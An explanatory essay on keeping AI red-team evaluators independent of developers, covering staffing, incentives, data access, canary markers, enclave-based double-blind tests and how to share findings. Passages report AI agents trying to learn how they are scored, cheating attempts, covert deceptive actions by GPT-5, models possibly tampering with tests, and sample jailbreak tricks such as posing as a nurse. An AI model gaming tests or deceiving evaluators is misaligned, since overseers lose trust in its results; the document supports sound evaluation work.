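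NIST's action MS-1.3-003 covers only part of technical independence. A red team can comply and still take its list of attacks from the developers, in which case it will probably share their blind spots. It can also comply while the product lead sets its schedule and pays for its tools. IEEE 1012 also allows weaker arrangements, including one in which the developer's organisation supplies the reviewers, preferably people who did not work on the system. The chatbot company's team of eight would roughly fit that arrangement.

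Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and have other staff validate them. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. NIST's Playbook still cites SR 11-7, but three US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. It also excludes generative AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so a chatbot company can use it only as an analogy.

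Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. The engineer has the expertise to challenge her own model but isn't independent. The new red team may be independent but still lack standing if the company can ignore its report without giving a reason.

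The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. This is a serious objection to relying on registers and reporting lines. A separate team that tries 30 obvious prompts in an afternoon is worse than a developer who spends two weeks attacking her own model. But board members, customers and regulators will find it hard to judge how rigorous a test was, and fairly easy to find out who ran it. A company should therefore check the structure, but recognise that this doesn't establish the quality of the test. Reporting how many attacks the team tried, and for how long, would help people judge that quality.

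The new guidance still lists misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. Under the guidance, a bank should usually validate a model before first using it, but can use it earlier in urgent cases if it tells the people involved about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. A chatbot company could treat staffing exceptions similarly. If a developer has to score the test because nobody else is available, the company might release the chatbot to only a few customers until an independent grader has checked her scores.

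### When everyone has the same boss and the same shares

Even when a company separates its teams carefully, their reporting lines meet somewhere, usually at the chief executive. If she has promised investors a September launch, she can overrule the red team or let it know that bad news is unwelcome. The evaluators' manager may then soften the report before she sees it.

Companies can reduce this risk by giving someone other than the chief executive a role in the decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in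 detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. It was also unclear who could make the final decision on significant actions, such as pausing development, or veto them.

These scores measure what companies have promised in public documents, which may differ from what they do. A company could have a risk officer and never mention it. Stelling and colleagues also worked for SaferAI when they wrote the study, and they used its earlier proposal as their standard. Even so, an outsider can't tell from most of these documents whether a red team has anyone to turn to if the chief executive ignores its findings.

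A better arrangement would let the head of the red team send the unedited report to a board member, without asking permission, whenever the company releases a model against the team's advice. The board member would not need a veto, because the chief executive would know before deciding that she would have to explain her decision to someone who can dismiss her. This arrangement would work less well where the chief executive controls the board.

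Shares are harder to deal with because AI companies commonly give them to employees in every department. Suppose an evaluator owns shares worth $400,000 and has found a serious failure. If reporting it delays the launch and lowers the share price by 2%, she loses $8,000. If she keeps quiet, there is perhaps a 5% chance of a scandal that lowers the price by 30%, an expected loss of $6,000, so she is $2,000 better off saying nothing. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, her expected loss from silence rises to $12,000, and she is better off reporting the failure.

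Shares can encourage employees to be honest when the company is likely to suffer for its mistakes, especially if they have to keep the shares for several years. A launch bonus doesn't have this advantage because it is paid before most failures become public. But the share price reflects only harm to the company, so shareholders lose nothing if the chatbot helps someone poison a relative and nobody traces the advice back to it.

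A company can remove launch bonuses from evaluators' contracts, but it can't easily take back their shares, and skilled people may refuse to join the red team if it costs them $400,000. The company could bar evaluators from selling shares shortly before or after a release. For its most dangerous models, it would be safer to have people without shares do at least part of the scoring, which usually means outsiders.

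### A version for ten people

NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (July 2026) describes a small in-house test of an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. The testers were five employees of NORC, a US research organisation, and included researchers in health communication and public health. NORC says it recruited them for "varied and independent perspectives". Five testers is a realistic number for a small organisation. However, testers can bring independent perspectives without being independent of development. A health researcher who had helped to write an assistant's model answers might notice things that programmers miss, but she would still be testing her own work.

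A firm of ten needs much less machinery than a large laboratory. Suppose five of its employees, including the chief executive, have worked on the model, and the other five handle sales, customer support, accounts and design. The firm could proceed as follows:

1. The office manager keeps the register, which fits on one page, and updates it whenever someone takes on a new task.
2. The head of customer support runs the exercise. She knows what users ask for and has not worked on the model.
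3. A developer sets up the test software and explains how it works, but does not choose the attacks or score the answers.
4. If only a developer knows enough to judge some of the answers, the chief executive approves an exception in writing, and another person scores the same answers without seeing the developer's scores.
5. Before the test, the office manager compares the evaluators' names with the records of code changes and training data. For ten people, this should take about an hour.
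6. The head of customer support sends her report to the chief executive and to one investor or adviser at the same time.

Formal waiting periods make little sense here, because the firm can't leave a tenth of its staff idle. It can instead keep a list of who has read which held-out prompts, and write new prompts when one of those people joins development. The chief executive is a poor choice to approve exceptions, since she has worked on the model, but there may be no better one. Sending each approval to the investor would at least let someone outside the firm object.

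The head of customer support may also lack the skill to attack a chatbot well. She could spend a few days reading about known attacks, or the firm could pay a specialist to help her. If she tries only simple requests, the developers should be free to suggest harder ones, as long as she decides which to use and the developers don't train the chatbot on them before the test.

If all ten employees of a firm have worked on the model, the firm cannot separate evaluators from developers internally. It could exchange evaluators for two days with another small company that is not a competitor, or pay an outsider to score the answers. The outsider can concentrate on borderline answers. If 60 of 500 answers are unclear and each takes five minutes, scoring them takes five hours. A random sample of the others would also be worth scoring, because a developer may have marked some failures as obvious passes.

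How much separation a firm needs should depend on what its model is used for as well as on the firm's size. The Federal Reserve lets banks with simple operations do less to oversee their models, but it also recommends more rigorous oversight of models that matter more to a bank's business. A ten-person firm whose chatbot advises thousands of hospital patients on their medicines should pay for outside evaluators, even if half of its own staff have never worked on the model.

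## Separating the data: access rights and sealed tests

The chatbot company now has a separate red team with its own manager, but the team saves its transcripts on the drive that the engineer's training script reads from. The next version of the chatbot could learn from the test prompts without anyone on either team breaking a rule. To prevent this, the company has to decide who may open each kind of record and then set up its systems to enforce those decisions.

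### Who may open what

For a test that the company wants to use again, the access rights might look like this:

| Record | Evaluators | Developers | Privacy staff | Release decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant identities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Raw transcripts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Held-out prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scores | Yes | Pass or fail only | No | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes | No | No |
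| Training data | Yes-or-no lookups | Yes | Yes | No |

Evaluators don't need participants' names because they can link each participant's sessions by number, although whoever runs a live session will learn some names. Participants might hold back if their names were visible to developers or to the people who decide on the release, some of whom may be their managers.

Raw transcripts contain personal details, and a developer could add the transcripts to the training data in seconds. So developers instead get edited examples of the failures they have to fix, and decision-makers can read the same examples alongside the failure rates.

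A developer who reads held-out prompts may write training examples that resemble them. Decision-makers are a less obvious risk, but the head of product might quote a memorable prompt in a meeting with the tuning team. Privacy staff don't need these prompts if they have already checked the transcripts that the prompts come from. They don't need the scores either, though this is the least important restriction in the table, because a failure rate reveals little about anyone.

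The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators can usually test a chatbot by sending it messages. A few tests, such as those that measure activity inside the model, require the weights, and the company could allow these on a machine from which nobody can copy files. Privacy staff and decision-makers don't need the weights. To protect the people whose details are in the training data, the data custodian searches it for evaluators and tells them only yes or no. Decision-makers have no reason to read the data.

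Anyone who does two of these jobs has the access rights of both, so the table depends on an accurate staff register. The table leaves out system administrators, who can usually open everything. The company could require two administrators to approve any access to the held-out prompts.

### Ordinary controls and how they fail

The first step is to give the red team its own storage and accounts, which developers and their scripts can't open. But copies of the data can still end up elsewhere. An evaluator may paste a funny answer into the company chat, or a search tool with permission to read every folder may add the prompts to its index.

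Running the tests on the chatbot creates a bigger gap, because every prompt goes to servers that developers usually maintain, and these servers often log requests for debugging. An engineer who can't open the red team's folder may still find all 500 prompts in the server log. The company can avoid this by having its security staff copy the finished model to a separate server, switch off request logging there and block the developers' accounts.

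Access logs record who opened which file and when. They discourage people from opening files out of curiosity, and after a leak they help the company work out which prompts to replace. But they can't undo the exposure, and they can be hard to interpret. If a nightly script copies everything on a drive into the training store, for example, the log shows only routine activity by the script's account. An automatic alert whenever an account outside the red team opens the held-out prompts would catch this on the first night. The logs should be stored where neither developers nor evaluators can edit them.

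Automatic deletion limits how long a forgotten file can leak into the training data. It doesn't help if the training script collected the file before it was deleted, and it often misses backups and downloaded copies. It also makes later checks harder, because a company that has deleted its old test prompts can't search new training data for them. One solution is to keep hashes of short passages from the prompts and compare them with hashes of passages from the training data. This lets the company check for the prompts without storing them as readable text.

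Evaluators can also put a marker in their files, a long random string such as 32 hexadecimal digits that appears nowhere else. Before each training run, a filter removes every document that contains the marker. Some public test sets carry markers so that any company can filter them out, but this doesn't always work. BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, has a marker, but OpenAI still found parts of the collection in GPT-4's training data.

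If evaluators mark a transcript only at the top and a program later cuts it into ten pieces, nine of the pieces will have no marker and will pass the filter. Evaluators should therefore mark every prompt and answer in the file separately. However, they shouldn't send the marker to the chatbot, because a model that has learned to associate it with tests might behave better whenever it appears. The prompts in a server log will then have no marker, so the filter has to recognise them by the red team's account names.

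A marker can also reveal a leak after training. If evaluators enter the first 24 digits and the model supplies the last eight, it was almost certainly trained on the code, since the chance of guessing eight hexadecimal digits is about one in 4.3 billion. If the model gets them wrong, the evaluators have learned little, because models often fail to memorise text that appears only once in their training data.

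### Agreements not to keep prompts

If the chatbot company rents its model from a larger developer, it can't switch off logging itself and has to rely on the developer's promise not to log, as most outside evaluators do. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, requires every company whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means the company does not store the prompts. It still calls the puzzles it sends to these companies "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. To limit the damage, it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

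ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version, the public puzzles are easier, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when a model can solve nearly all the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, the public puzzles are harder, so a leak of semi-private puzzles would widen the gap.

A further set of puzzles is fully private, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize uses the private set for a competition in which it runs programs that entrants submit. In 2025, entrants could see their semi-private scores during the contest, but ARC Prize scored them on the private set only once, after the contest closed. They had to publish their solutions before receiving their private scores,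 so they couldn't use those scores to improve their entries. Commercial models, including the best-known ones, are scored on the more exposed semi-private set because their developers don't hand them over to be run elsewhere.

Some developers refuse to promise zero retention. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its most capable Claude models, including when customers used them through another company's cloud. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under this rule, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, the rule was meant to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. After customers objected, Anthropic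 introduced a system that it said offered the same privacy as zero retention.

Red teams are especially likely to run into this conflict because their prompts look like misuse. Under the June terms, Anthropic could keep prompts for longer than 30 days if they were part of a safety investigation, and a request for help with a nerve agent could easily start one. Storing a prompt for an investigation is very different from training on it, but the test owner has to trust the developer not to train on the copy for as long as it exists.

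### When a developer owns the test

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no special access to its unpublished puzzles. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, started with a different arrangement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

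Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have told them more.

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, and critics questioned whether OpenAI's access to the problems had helped. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse to put the agreement in writing.

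*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* quotes another critic, who was worried about uses other than training. For example, OpenAI could have used the problems to check whether a program for grading a model's reasoning worked properly. This criticism doesn't show that OpenAI did so, but it shows why an agreement should also cover choosing between versions of a model and checking the tools used to train it.

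Epoch AI's descriptions of the holdout set also differ. In its LessWrong comment, Epoch AI called the set "unseen" and said OpenAI had no access to it. In its later clarification, it said it was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

Withholding the solutions is useful in mathematics because hard problems take experts a long time to solve, so a developer can't easily mark its model's answers without the solutions. But a set of 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model's true accuracy were 25% on both sets, the difference between its scores on the 50 problems and on the other 250 would have a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance.

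Red-team evaluators have to withhold their prompts, because they would gain much less by withholding only the solutions. The right response to a request for a forged prescription is a refusal, and an engineer can write one as soon as she has read the request.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Evaluators would depend less on promises if the developer had no practical way to read their prompts. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed several ways to achieve this. One is to have a trusted third party run the test. Another is to run the model and the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read.

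OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side put real secrets at risk. Once everything was set up, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation used only five rows of the biology dataset.

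On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial of double-blind evaluation, in which the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The prompts and weights in the trial were real secrets. Two organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. These prompts covered topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

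Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares prompts and evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software, which works like a fingerprint.
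4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real code and confidential material, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

In the third step, the chip signs with a key that it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator sends a random number with her request, and the signed reply has to include it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. If the fingerprint matches the one she expects, she knows which software is running. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at each start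 and destroys at the end, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data.

A matching fingerprint does not show that the software is safe, because even a program that emails every prompt to the developer can have a matching fingerprint. Somebody has to read the code, which is difficult when both sides want to keep some of it secret. OpenMined's software therefore checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that sends data over a network. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't pass on her prompts, and the developer can be fairly confident that it won't pass on the model's weights.

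The pilot showed that two organisations could complete this procedure with confidential material. Trask and colleagues don't report how often Gemini gave harmful answers, so the results don't show how safe the model is. They cite an earlier estimate that enclaves of this kind need less than 5% extra computing, and write that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. Everyone who signed the technical report works for a participating organisation, so the report isn't an independent check of the pilot.

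### Trusting the hardware and its operator

In theory, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer conspire, or someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. The pilot offered weaker protection because Google developed the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the enclave's report on its software.

Some of the code that runs Gemini was also proprietary, and the engineers found it too hard to replace for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the approved list, and it accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because Google uses private signing keys to build it.

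Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical details support a slightly weaker claim, that Google would probably have had to take deliberate steps to see them. This is still much better than an ordinary connection, through which prompts reach the developer as readable text and can end up in a log by accident. It may well be enough for AVERI's purposes. But a government testing a model with classified questions would have good reason to insist on another company's cloud and on code it can inspect in full.

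The chatbot company doesn't need any of this for its own red team, because both teams already trust the same employer. A separate server without request logs would prevent most accidental leaks with much less effort.

### Scores and live conversations

An enclave can't prevent leaks through the results it releases. A pass-or-fail result gives the developer only one bit. The number of failures on 500 prompts gives up to about 9 bits, and separate counts for ten topics with 50 prompts each give up to about 57. As more bits are released, the bound from Dwork and colleagues offers far less protection against a misleading next score. In the double-blind procedure, evaluators can limit these leaks by refusing to approve further runs or by having the results sent only to themselves.

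Human red teaming is harder to seal than the tests in both pilots, which used prompts that the evaluators had prepared in advance. AILuminate consists of single artificial prompts, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the lack of sustained conversations among its limitations. A human red-teamer reads each answer before deciding what to write next, and may need 30 messages to get a chatbot to help with a forged prescription.

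Such conversations are probably possible in an enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the answers itself, and a chat program could do the same for each message. But the developer would have to approve the program without knowing what people would ask the model. It might also worry that a rival would use thousands of answers to train its own model. If the chatbot froze mid-conversation, the developer's engineers couldn't read the conversation to find out why. And if twenty volunteers typed at home, their prompts would be on twenty computers that the enclave doesn't protect.

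Evaluators could instead upload an AI attacker that holds the conversations inside the enclave. Nobody would then have to see the messages during the test, but the evaluators would lose the nurse's knowledge of how a real user might ask for painkillers. The attacker would also need computing power, which is already a constraint for large models. The pilot with AVERI used a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need secure clusters of processors.

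Chatbots that search the web are another problem, because an enclave that blocks outgoing messages blocks searches too. If evaluators allow searches, the chatbot may put parts of a secret prompt into a query. ARC Prize leaves web search off for this reason. A red team could supply stored copies of some web pages, though this would make the test less realistic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents being tested in July had tried to find out how they were being scored, so scoring material must also be kept out of the model's reach. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help stop a model from tampering with its test, because any change to the software would alter the fingerprint and halt the run. This may not work for every change, since the enclave fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, and a model might alter something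 later. It is safer to keep the answer key and the grading program on a separate machine, and to grade the answers after the model has stopped running.

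## Passing findings back to developers

An engineer who hears only that the chatbot failed its test doesn't know whether to work on requests for forged prescriptions, prompts in Polish or very long conversations. But each detail she learns can end up in the training data and weaken the next test.

MS-1.3-003 bars builders from conducting the red-team exercise but leaves them free to explain the system to the evaluators beforehand and read the results afterwards. NIST notes that red teams often work with developers, and it lists debugging and better data among the uses of the results. It also recommends further analysis before an organisation acts on the results, so somebody has to sort the raw transcripts first.

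### What builders can tell the evaluators

A chatbot usually consists of a model, some standing instructions and one or more filters. When an attack fails, evaluators often can't tell which part stopped it. If a filter reads only the newest message, an engineer who worked on the chatbot can tell them so in five minutes, and they will then know to spread a request over several messages. Without the engineer's help, they might need a week to work this out.

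She can also tell them which safeguards are new and which weaknesses she already knows about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, suggests giving testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, instructions to outside testers may describe the model's known limitations, its existing safeguards and the risks to test first.

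Developers' help matters most for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or further training. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the software through which the model uses tools, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Some cooperation is normal in this work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which 12 were produced in partnership with developers and the other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

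Builders who brief the evaluators may also steer them. An engineer who thinks the new filter is the weak point will direct them to it, and they may then overlook the same things she did. To limit this, the red team could spend its first two days choosing its own targets and receive her written briefing on the third. Comparing the failures it finds before and after would give a rough idea of how much the briefing helped.

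### How much uninformed testers miss

The version of a model that a developer supplies can change an evaluator's result more than tenfold. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took covert, deceptive actions 2.46% of the time, while a "helpful-only" version, which is meant to comply rather than refuse, did so 28.36% of the time. The lower figure is the better guide to what users will encounter, but an evaluator with only the standard version could not have known how much higher the other version's rate was.

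Test results also depend heavily on tools and prompting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, cites earlier work by METR on tasks in which models act with some autonomy. For certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did. A poorly equipped tester could therefore rate a new model below an older one that somebody else had tested well.

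*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators miss dangerous capabilities because they get too little access, information and time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model messages and receive minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update. At the highest, they can also inspect the model's internals and train it further, which suits a release decision that depends on their results. The paper reviews other research and doesn't measure how much evaluators miss at each level.

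*Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever receive a model's training data, its written reasoning or even basic documentation. METR has been an exception. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

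Even generous help doesn't reveal the most a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests show only the minimum a model can do unless it cooperates, because a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol were also hard to interpret, despite its access, because they depended on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR estimated the length of task, in human working hours, that the model had a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

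Builders can underestimate their own models too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, and that an outsider with better tools or different intuitions may exceed it. Evaluators should therefore treat the builders' advice as a starting point.

Most of this evidence concerns dangerous capabilities and autonomous agents, and none of it compares the same red team with and without a briefing. The benefit may be smaller for an ordinary test of refusals. Still, the chatbot company's evaluators would learn a lot from testing a version without the filter. If the model helps with forged prescriptions 30% of the time without the filter and 1% with it, the filter is catching 29 of every 30 harmful answers the model gives, and anyone who gets around it will succeed far more often.

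### Choosing what to report

OpenAI usually asks outside red-teamers to record their findings in a set format. Common elements are the prompt and the answer, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. A company that keeps such records can send the categories and risk levels to developers while the prompts stay sealed. It can also send more:

| Report | What developers gain | What the test loses | Personal data that moves |
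|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by type of flaw | They know where to work and what to fix first | Very little, though they may concentrate on the listed topics | None, if no group is small enough to identify someone |
| A few sample prompts | They can reproduce the failure and try out a fix | The samples and anything close to them | Whatever an editor leaves in |
| The full set | They can check a fix against every known case | The whole set | Every story in the prompts, unless someone edits each one |
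| Joint repair session | Evaluators explain why an attack works and try to break the fix on the spot | The prompts they discuss and some of their ideas for new ones | Whatever people mention, including who wrote a prompt |

A summary, such as the high-level findings that Google DeepMind's red-teamers pass on, protects the test best, but developers can misread it. An engineer who hears only that the chatbot helps with forged prescriptions when users claim to be nurses may train it to refuse nurses' legitimate questions. Two or three sample prompts would show her that the chatbot gives in when someone asks it to "correct" a draft. The samples should cover different tricks, since she would learn about only one trick from five examples of it. An evaluator should also replace details from the original prompts, such as the nurse's brother, with invented ones.

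For most repairs, a summary with a few rewritten samples is probably the best choice. Editing a full set of 1,000 prompts at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to send them unedited.

A joint session is the quickest way to repair a flaw, but it can draw evaluators into development work. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes a red team that finds vulnerabilities and then works to fix them, for example by adding filters. Under NIST's rule, members of that team should not run the next exercise on the same model. Evaluators can explain why a proposed fix fails, but developers should write the fix.

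Some findings should go to whoever sets policy before they go to developers. OpenAI says a key challenge after a red-teaming exercise is working out which answers break an existing policy. If no policy applies, someone has to decide what the chatbot should do before the engineer can train it.

Developers should also avoid training on certain findings. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against its models' written reasoning, because such training pressures a model to hide its intentions. If a transcript shows the chatbot planning to mislead a user, training on it could remove the visible plan but not the behaviour. The red team can mark such a transcript "for diagnosis only".

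### Sharing half and sealing half

The easiest repair is to block exactly what the red team reported. In one of Ofcom's examples, misspelled prompts get past a content filter and the platform updates its list of prohibited prompts. That stops the listed misspellings, but users can invent others. The red team can check whether a repair blocks more than the reported prompts by withholding some of its successful prompts and trying them after the repair.

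Suppose evaluators have 1,000 prompts that got a chatbot to help with forged documents. They give the developers 500 at random and withhold the rest. After the developers change the model to fix the problem, the evaluators run all 1,000 prompts on the new version. The shared prompts succeed 10 times (2%) and the withheld ones 45 times (9%).

The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500), or about 1.4 points. A gap of nearly five standard errors is very unlikely to be chance, so the repair works better on the shared prompts than on the flaw in general. The repair is still useful, because 91% of the sealed prompts failed on the new version. But whoever decides on the release should see the 9% success rate for the sealed prompts, rather than the 2% for the shared prompts or the 5.5% average.

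The drop from 100% to 9% exaggerates the improvement, though. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and the red team kept only prompts that had succeeded, some of them by luck. If evaluators reran the sealed prompts on the old version, perhaps only 400 would succeed, and the fair comparison would be between 80% and 9%. The red team also wrote these prompts to attack the old version. People who attack the new version will look for its weaknesses, so evaluators need to try new attacks as well.

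### Splitting by type of attack

A small gap can be misleading if the two halves are too similar. The 1,000 prompts might consist of 20 wordings each of 50 types of attack, such as claiming to be a nurse or asking for a film prop. A random split would show developers about ten wordings of every type. They could then block only those 50 types, and the sealed half would show almost no gap because it contains the same types. If the red team instead picks 25 types at random and seals every wording of them, the sealed half tests whether the repair also stops types of attack that nobody has described to the developers.

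This makes the result less precise, because prompts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their results is 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 2.2, from 1.4 to 3.1 points. A gap of 7 points would then be a little over two standard errors.

The larger drawback is that developers hear nothing about half of the attack types and will probably leave some of those flaws open. As a compromise, the red team could seal ten types completely and share half of the wordings for the other 40. Developers would then see 400 prompts, and the red team would keep back 400 prompts of types the developers know and 200 of types they don't. Suppose that after the repair, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the shared prompts, 3% with the sealed prompts of known types and 25% with the unknown types. The developers would have fixed the tricks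 they saw and missed the underlying flaw. This would not be surprising, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that training often changes a model's behaviour only shallowly and leaves harmful capabilities accessible.

### When to open the sealed prompts

The 45 sealed prompts that still succeed are known ways of getting harmful help, and the company can't withhold them from its developers indefinitely to preserve the test. It should normally share the sealed half with them as soon as it has made the release decision that depended on those prompts. The developers can then fix the remaining failures while the evaluators write a new sealed set.

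A model that fails the test may need several more rounds of repair, and scoring each round on the same sealed prompts would lead to adaptive overfitting. The red team could divide the 500 prompts into batches, use one per round and open each to the developers after scoring it, but small batches give imprecise results. At a failure rate of 9%, the standard error for 100 prompts is 2.9 points, so evaluators could not reliably tell that rate from a 5% limit. It would be better to use two batches of 100 for the intermediate rounds and keep 300 prompts for the release decision, where the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

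The red team should retire sealed prompts early if a developer has read them. It should also replace any set on which every recent version scores close to zero, because that set can no longer show whether one version is safer than another.

### The case for closer collaboration

Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as a collaborative search for what a company did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, rather than as a contest to break a system. They accept that a company need not address every risk its red team finds, but they want it to track the findings, rank them by risk, act on them and check that any fix causes no new problems. Without this, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also recommend a dedicated blue team of defenders who work with the red team. In cybersecurity, such close cooperation is called purple teaming.

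On this view, sealing prompts looks perverse because the red team withholds weaknesses it knows about. The objection is stronger for conventional software, where rerunning an attack after a repair often shows whether the repair worked. Retesting a chatbot with the reported prompts shows much less. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Their argument is a good reason to repair flaws quickly and open the sealed prompts soon, but it doesn't require builders to score the test.

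Another objection is that separation makes developers less open. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2000 warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people may share less about vulnerabilities if a company treats it as one. An engineer who expects the red team's report to affect her annual review has good reason not to mention that she never tested a filter in Polish. A company can reduce this problem by forbidding managers to use red-team findings in staff reviews.

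Evaluators can cooperate with developers and still criticize their work. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR for an outside review of its February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. An internal evaluator who answers to the same chief executive as the developers might find it harder to write such a criticism.

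Feffer and colleagues mainly criticise companies and policymakers for using red teaming to reassure people. They examined six exercises, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found no standard for reporting results. Only half of the exercises had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. They argue that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". The exercises are now old, and the researchers could judge only what companies had disclosed. However, separating evaluators from developers would not answer the criticism, because a company could still announce that an independent team had tested its chatbot, then keep the findings secret and fix nothing.

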